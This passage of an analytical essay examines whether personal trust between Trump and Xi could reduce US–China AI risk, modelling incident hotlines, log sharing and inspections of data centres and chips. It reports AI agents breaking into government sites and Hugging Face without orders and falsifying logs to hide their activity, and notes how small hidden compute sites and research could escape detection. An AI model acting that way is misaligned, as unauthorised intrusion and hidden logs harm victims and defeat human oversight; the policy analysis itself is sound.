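It is also uncertain whether the AI dialogue has met since the Washington summit. Sputnik, the Russian state outlet that published *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), also reported on 11 November that the two countries were "launching" a new AI dialogue, citing the treasury secretary. That could mean a first session or just another announcement. A week later, Veja wrote in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that it expected officials to settle the details of the incident channel in the coming days.

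If delegates did meet, they attracted much less attention than the 2024 Geneva delegations, whose governments both gave accounts of the talks. The Board of Trade is better documented, with China's Commerce Ministry saying that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would soon follow. The Straits Times quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chips and that early results could build trust for harder subjects.

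Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. By the end of November they had not announced any further agreement on AI.

### Airport welcomes and chip controls

Trump and Xi have become visibly friendlier during 2026. In September Trump went to Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington, to greet Xi as he arrived. On 18 November Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, the first time he had done this for any foreign leader since he took power in 2012. They hugged beside the aircraft, and Trump later said that the ceremony, with its soldiers and crowds of children, had shown great respect. The next day he called Xi "my friend" in his opening remarks and said they would never have a problem while both were in charge.

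Xi was more reserved. He told Trump that his efforts would "go down in history", but he also stressed managing differences and acting on what they had already agreed. In the Chinese-language account by 杨 and 王, only Trump speaks of a deepening friendship. Chinese leaders are usually formal in public, so the difference may reflect custom more than feeling. Either way, most of the evidence for a personal friendship comes from Trump, who has praised many leaders.

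On 16 November, two days before the hug, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The rule also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury Department directed and wrote the rule. Bessent saw no conflict between the rule and the AI dialogue he had negotiated, and said on CNBC that a human role in military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

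The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a suspected Chinese agent. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had already told Washington to stop using spy stories as a pretext for technology restrictions (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026). In the same answer, she said China was ready to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. After the rule appeared, her ministry called it a classic case of economic coercion. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Xi went to the airport.

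China has also been slow to deliver on the earlier truce. Chinese exports of rare earths to the United States were still about 75 per cent below their level before China introduced its controls, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies cited by CNN. In its September fact sheet, the White House said the two countries were still working on the shortages.

Friendly meetings have not stopped either government from using its strongest means of pressure. But the chip rule is weak evidence about whether Trump's attitude to Xi has changed, because Washington may impose such controls whether or not the leaders get along. It also tightened its technology controls a month before Woodside and two weeks after Lima, under a different president. Evidence that Trump had softened the rule, or refused to soften it, would be more informative. He said on 20 November that he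 wanted only "older chips" sold to China and would be content with no sales at all, though he added that China would then make its own.

Trump's promise that there would be no problem is also less reliable after the midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January, so Xi must now also judge a Congress that he has not met and that Trump does not control. CNN's analysis suggests that the Democrats may restrain Trump's tariffs, which would suit Beijing, but they have also demanded stricter technology controls since the Nvidia scandal. Han Lin, who follows China for the same consultancy as Chen, tells American clients who want something from Beijing to ask soon, because "the G20 is the last chance". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) likewise expects politics in Washington to test the truce.

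### How a sceptic and a believer would read the record

The leaders' promises on AI arguably became less precise as their personal relations grew warmer. Biden and Xi were never close, and Biden was about to leave office when they made the clearest commitment of the three years. Trump and Xi have hugged, exchanged airport welcomes and met three times in one year, but by Trump's account they did not discuss what their limits on AI would be. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the incident channel, the most practical result of those meetings.

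A sceptic would also say that a government determined to win the AI race could make all of these statements. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference where he announced joint guardrails. A promise to keep humans involved in major military operations would not slow his laboratories or his generals. Xi would lose nothing by calling for human control, and he would look like the more responsible leader. On this reading, the meetings produced only talk about AI, and the two governments' real policies are in their export controls.

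The sceptic can't conclude from only two cases, Lima and Shenzhen, that friendship makes agreements vaguer. Nuclear launch is an unusually easy subject to agree on, because hardly anyone wants a machine to make that decision. Biden and Xi might have done no better than Trump and Xi on other military uses of AI.

Supporters of personal diplomacy could point first to the change in Trump's position. In September he wanted to leave AI exactly as it was, but eight weeks later, after another conversation with Xi, he favoured joint limits. Xi's position hardly changed. He called for human control in almost the same words in both cities, so if either leader influenced the other, Xi influenced Trump. Holmes could add that Trump may have learned in person that Xi's concern about losing control of AI was genuine, which the readouts could not have shown him.

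There are other explanations for Trump's change of tone. KJZZ mentions a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He had also just lost an election in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited data-centre building. He might have started talking about guardrails that month even if he had not met Xi. A record of what he told his advisers on the flights to and from Asia would help to separate the effect of the meeting from that of the election.

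Wheeler's theory draws attention to Xi's behaviour after the chip rule. A leader who saw the rule as a personal betrayal might have sent a minister to the airport. Xi came himself, which is consistent with believing that Trump meant well and blaming the rule on the American agencies and the Nvidia scandal. But he also wanted the summit he was hosting to go smoothly, and he had a trade truce to protect, which was due to expire on 10 January 2027. He gave up very little by being courteous, and his Commerce Ministry had already made the threat.

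### Later acts that would tell them apart

A shared written definition of human involvement in military decisions might help to decide between these readings. More warm words in Miami would not, because a sceptic and a believer would both expect them. Suppose the believer gives a 60 per cent chance that the two governments will publish such a definition within a year, and the sceptic gives it 15 per cent. Publication would favour the believer's reading by four to one, while a year without it would favour the sceptic's by about two to one.

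A text with a definition that every weapon in both arsenals already satisfied would be another promise that required neither country to change anything. If either country had to change or cancel a system, Kydd would regard the text as a costly signal, and even a sceptic should become more confident about that country's intentions. The text would support personal diplomacy in particular only if a president had accepted the change or cancellation against his officials' advice and had given his impression of the other leader as the reason.

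China's response to the chip controls could provide an earlier test of whether trust between the leaders matters. If Xi is holding back countermeasures because he wants a successful meeting in Miami and an extension of the truce, he will have much less reason to do so after he has both. A sceptic would then expect China to restrict rare earths further if Washington kept the rule. If Xi still held back, with no summit ahead and nothing obvious to gain, the case that trust matters would be stronger. It would be stronger still if Chinese officials had privately recommended retaliation and Xi had overruled them because he trusted Trump.

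A serious AI incident would test the relationship more directly. Veja mentions OpenAI agents that broke into American and Australian government websites in 2026, apparently without anyone ordering them to. If agents from an American company did the same to a Chinese ministry, Xi would have to decide whether to believe Trump's assurance that it was an accident. A sceptic would expect him to wait for his own investigators. If he accepted the assurance before they reported, and they later found that it was true, this would be the first good evidence that the meetings had given him a basis for trust that a readout could not.

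## How far personal trust could reduce AI risk between the United States and China

Xi could send officials to talk about AI without trusting Trump at all, but he would need a good deal of trust to let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre. Leaders who trusted each other might order reluctant officials to talk, convince each other that their stated fears of losing control of AI are sincere, believe each other's warnings during an incident, and accept inspections that expose secrets. Self-interest may be enough to bring about some of these steps, while others may not happen even with complete trust.

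### Ordering reluctant officials to talk

Chinese officials have little freedom to answer American calls on their own initiative. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer. A leader with some confidence in his counterpart could shorten the delay by ordering officials in advance to answer. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, similarly argues that signals from the leaders give officials in both governments political cover to do practical work. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that official AI talks had lapsed for two years when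 Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them.

Giving such an order does not take much trust, though. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI since 2019, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits its survival to mutual interest, "not mutual trust". Xiao, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre involved, also thinks practical cooperation can go ahead without trust. George Chen, the consultant, was less hopeful, saying in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. These views are compatible if the two countries can start talks without trust but need it to make concessions.

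Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial dialogues, to rate the chance of productive talks on 12 topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of these people through personal contacts, so the poll is weak evidence about expert opinion. But the former officials had attended many talks that leaders had ordered, and they did not expect a leader's order to be enough to make talks productive.

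### Showing that a fear of losing control is sincere

Xi has repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and has recently drawn attention to "technological loss of control". In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describe this as one sign that the two governments are coming to see the risks similarly. They argue that if both governments believe they need a safety channel, neither will suspend it to get concessions on something else. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, urged officials in September 2026 to discuss the loss of human control seriously despite the lack of trust. A president who could tell in person that Xi's fear was real would have more reason to believe that a Chinese proposal for limits was sincere.

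But sincere fears can also serve a country's interests. After the Washington summit, CBS News quoted Trump as saying, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." Beijing, according to Kimmel, may see proposals for a safety agreement as a covert way to contain China's rise, and Americans have given it some grounds for this suspicion. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his September essay calling for a slowdown that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, defended the new talks partly because they would help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

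Trump could therefore be right both that Xi fears losing control of AI and that Xi would like the United States to slow down first. The two leaders may not fear the same thing. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, the phrase can refer to protecting users or to protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. A government's actions at home are a better guide to its concerns. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and a government that was only pretending to worry about AI would have less reason to prepare its own officials for such incidents.

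### Making a warning believed

If AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A leader might be more willing to believe such a message from someone he knows.

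In an invented example, an AI agent built by an American company shuts down part of a Chinese city's power grid, and the American president telephones China's leader to say that nobody ordered it. Before the call, the Chinese leader thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Not retaliating is the right choice only if an accident is at least two-thirds likely, the same as the trust threshold in the earlier model. For the call alone to justify not retaliating, it would have to be at least twice as likely after an accident as after an attack.

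After an accident, the US president would probably call the Chinese leader to explain, say 90 per cent of the time. But a president who had ordered the attack would want to avoid retaliation, and might call with the same explanation 75 per cent of the time. The call is therefore only 1.2 times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate attack. If the Chinese leader had thought the two equally likely, the call would raise the probability of an accident from 50 to about 55 per cent. The Chinese leader needs further evidence that an attacker would find harder to supply.

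| Evidence, in order of arrival | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an accident so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President calls, within minutes | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Company shuts the agent down, within an hour | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 64% |
| Logs show no human order, next day | 80% | 40% | 2 | 78% |
| Joint forensic work agrees, after two weeks | 60% | 15% | 4 | 94% |

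The last figure is too high if the investigators rely on the same machines that produced the logs, because the two pieces of evidence are not independent. Logs can also be falsified. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their activity this way when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the Americans produced no logs that supported their story, the probability of an accident would fall from 64 to 38 per cent, although an innocent company might withhold its logs to protect trade secrets.

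Trust between the leaders would matter most in the first hours. If it raised the Chinese leader's starting estimate from 50 to 60 per cent, he would reach 73 per cent as soon as the agent shut down, and would not have to wait another day for the logs. That day could be very valuable if automated defences on both sides were already responding to each other.

A firm arrangement for sharing logs could also make the call more credible before any logs arrived, because a president who expects investigators to check his story risks a great deal by lying. If this reduced the share of attackers who would make the call from 75 to 45 per cent, the call would have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would be just enough on its own.

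### What a sincere leader may not know

The president in the example could be honest and still be wrong, because an intelligence agency or a military unit might have launched the attack without telling him. Suppose the Chinese leader can always tell whether the president is lying, and so is certain that he ordered nothing. If half of such attacks were launched without the president's knowledge, a sincere denial would be twice as likely after an accident as after an attack, and the probability of an accident would reach exactly two-thirds. If more than half were, the president's denial alone could not justify restraint.

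Both leaders may also be sincere but misinformed. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN report described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026). If Trump had accused Xi of shipping the parts, he could have sincerely believed the accusation.

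Leaders depend on AI companies to tell them about accidents. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. Chinese companies may tell their government more than they tell the public, since China requires rapid reporting of serious incidents, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The same article says New York's RAISE Act gives companies about 72 hours to report. A president might therefore have to give assurances within minutes about an event that the company responsible need not report for three days.

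A call from a trusted and perfectly informed leader may prevent a war after an AI accident takes down a power grid, but it does not make such accidents less likely. Better testing would, and the two countries could share testing methods even if their leaders did not like each other. Scott Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release.

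### Proposals for the incident channel

The channel agreed in September still needs rules on what it is for. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The power cut in the example would count under all three views, but many break-ins would count only under Triolo's.

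A low bar for reporting could help each government build a record of accurate reports. If one government had reported a dozen minor break-ins and the other had found those reports accurate, the second would have some reason to believe the next one. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working, and these could build the same kind of record. But with every report, a government reveals something about its own companies' weaknesses to a rival.

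Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments about blame out of the channel, along with clearly adversarial incidents that a government attributes to a state. This makes sense for technical staff, who can exchange facts more easily if they do not have to accuse each other. But in the example, the Chinese leader needs to know whether the power cut was an attack. The channel could carry the shutdown notice and the logs, while the president said that nobody had ordered the attack.

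American calls on the existing hotlines to China have often gone unanswered. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could not get through during the balloon incident of 2023. In each case China had a political reason to refuse, so a faster connection would not have helped.

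Elmgren and Koh therefore prefer civilian agencies, arguing that military contacts suffer first when relations worsen. They suggest that the State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. In the example, these agencies could find the company and confirm the shutdown faster than a general could. But if China's armed forces were already preparing a response, a general would also need to hear the news, which is a good argument for linking the civilian channel to Jiang's military hotline. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

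Elmgren and Koh propose sharing technical facts voluntarily, with no enforceable commitments. This makes the channel easier to agree on but weakens it when it matters most, because a government that receives no logs cannot tell a secretive company from an attacker. It would help to agree beforehand on a short list of facts to share, which could include when the agent first acted, who started it, and proof that it has stopped. Refusing to supply these would be more suspicious than refusing a request for all the evidence, and supplying them would expose fewer secrets. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

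*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes adding a joint review after each incident, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. A review would come too late to affect the first decision about retaliation, but it would let each side find out whether the other had told the truth, which should affect how much it believes what the other says in the next call.

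### Inspections and what they can check

A hotline does not limit what either country builds. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to aim for some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect that the two governments might cooperate on such a treaty only if each could check the other's compliance.

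Some checks would need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such access can often substitute for technical methods that nobody has yet perfected. They conclude that strong political will could make ambitious agreements possible. Personal trust could contribute to that will. Inspectors may see trade or military secrets, but a leader who believes his rival wants safety has less reason to keep them out. Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections for the INF Treaty.

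Other researchers are trying to reduce what inspectors have to see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped code, or hash, for all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The hash does not reveal the data, but the operator can later show that the declared work would have produced the same hash. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current that an AI chip draws for signs of what the chip is doing. The experiments used an Nvidia H200, which was sometimes secretly used to train a model when it was supposed to be serving users. This method was tested on one chip, but it would have to work in data centres that have many thousands of chips and whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

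All these methods apply to computers that inspectors already know about. INF inspectors could count missiles, but an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so most proposals count chips instead. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think it is feasible to monitor chips at declared sites and to follow new ones from the few factories that make them. Finding hidden chips is much harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

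Large data centres are easier for satellites to find than small ones. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its floor area. One a tenth that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one a hundredth that size fits inside a 12-metre container. An image classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site of about 100 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than these public ones, but outsiders don't know how much better.

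Limits on research would be even harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study that found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could reliably detect research on that scale. However, many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so frontier researchers still need bigger experiments, which are easier to detect. Scher also estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are capable of such work, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

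Scher lists 28 ways to verify or encourage compliance, from whistleblower rewards to reviews of computer code. One is lie detection, although Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Another is for leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a secret AI project is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. A leader running such a project would be encouraging his own scientists to report him, so the declaration would be better evidence of his sincerity than a private assurance.

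Imperfect inspection leaves much of the work to trust. If inspectors would catch only half of the cheating, the payoff from cooperating with a cheat in the earlier model is 0.75 on average instead of 1.5, and cooperation is worthwhile when

4p + 0.75(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 5/9.

A leader would still have to be about 56 per cent sure of his rival, compared with 33 per cent if the inspectors were reliable. Leaders therefore most need personal trust for the small, hidden projects that inspectors are least likely to find. But a leader's sincerity is also the weakest evidence about these projects, because he may not know about them himself.

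*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, so neither leader would have to take the other's word, or an international agency's, about what happened in the data centres. The draft borrows language from the 1972 treaty on missile defence, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

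### When the race moves faster than the leaders meet

Trump said in September that the United States led China in AI by at least a year, and perhaps two. Chan thinks this confidence makes Trump freer to approve talks. If so, he may become less willing to talk as the lead shrinks, even if he was sincere when he promised to continue. Xi has a similar problem, because he would give up more by showing restraint if China were about to overtake the United States.

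Even a perfectly accurate judgement of a rival would therefore go out of date much sooner than in the earlier example, which assumed four years. If each month brought a 5 per cent chance that a shift in the race would change the rival's mind, the probability that he was still committed would fall below two-thirds after eight months. At 10 per cent a month, it would take four months, roughly the time between the Beijing and Washington summits of 2026. More frequent meetings would help only if leaders could tell when a rival had changed his mind, and the rival would have good reason to hide it.

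An agreement can also become outdated between meetings. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to build a dangerous model, so a limit on the size of data centres has to come down to remain effective. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this makes hidden sites harder to find. Two leaders could keep every promise and still have an agreement that no longer covered the main danger two years later. A standing group of technical officials could revise the limit without waiting for a summit, if both leaders had given it the authority.

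### Evidence that personal trust had mattered

Friendly behaviour would not be enough to show trust, because leaders can have other reasons for it. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero attributes Xi's warmth in Shenzhen to his need to stop further American chip controls. Prompt answers on the new hotline would also be weak evidence if the two governments were getting on well. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials answered during a quarrel over Taiwan, having ignored earlier calls in similar circumstances, and if records showed that Xi had told them to answer because he believed Trump would not abuse the contact.

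If personal trust helped persuade a leader to allow inspections, we would expect him to have accepted more access than his security officials recommended and more than the other side's concessions could explain. If he admitted inspectors only after researchers had found a way to protect his secrets, the technology would be the main reason he agreed.

In an incident like the invented one, the most useful evidence would be the exact times of the leader's decisions. If he called off retaliation after the phone call but before he knew about the shutdown or the logs, and his advisers had heard the same words and wanted to strike, his opinion of the caller probably explains his decision, even if the caller lied.
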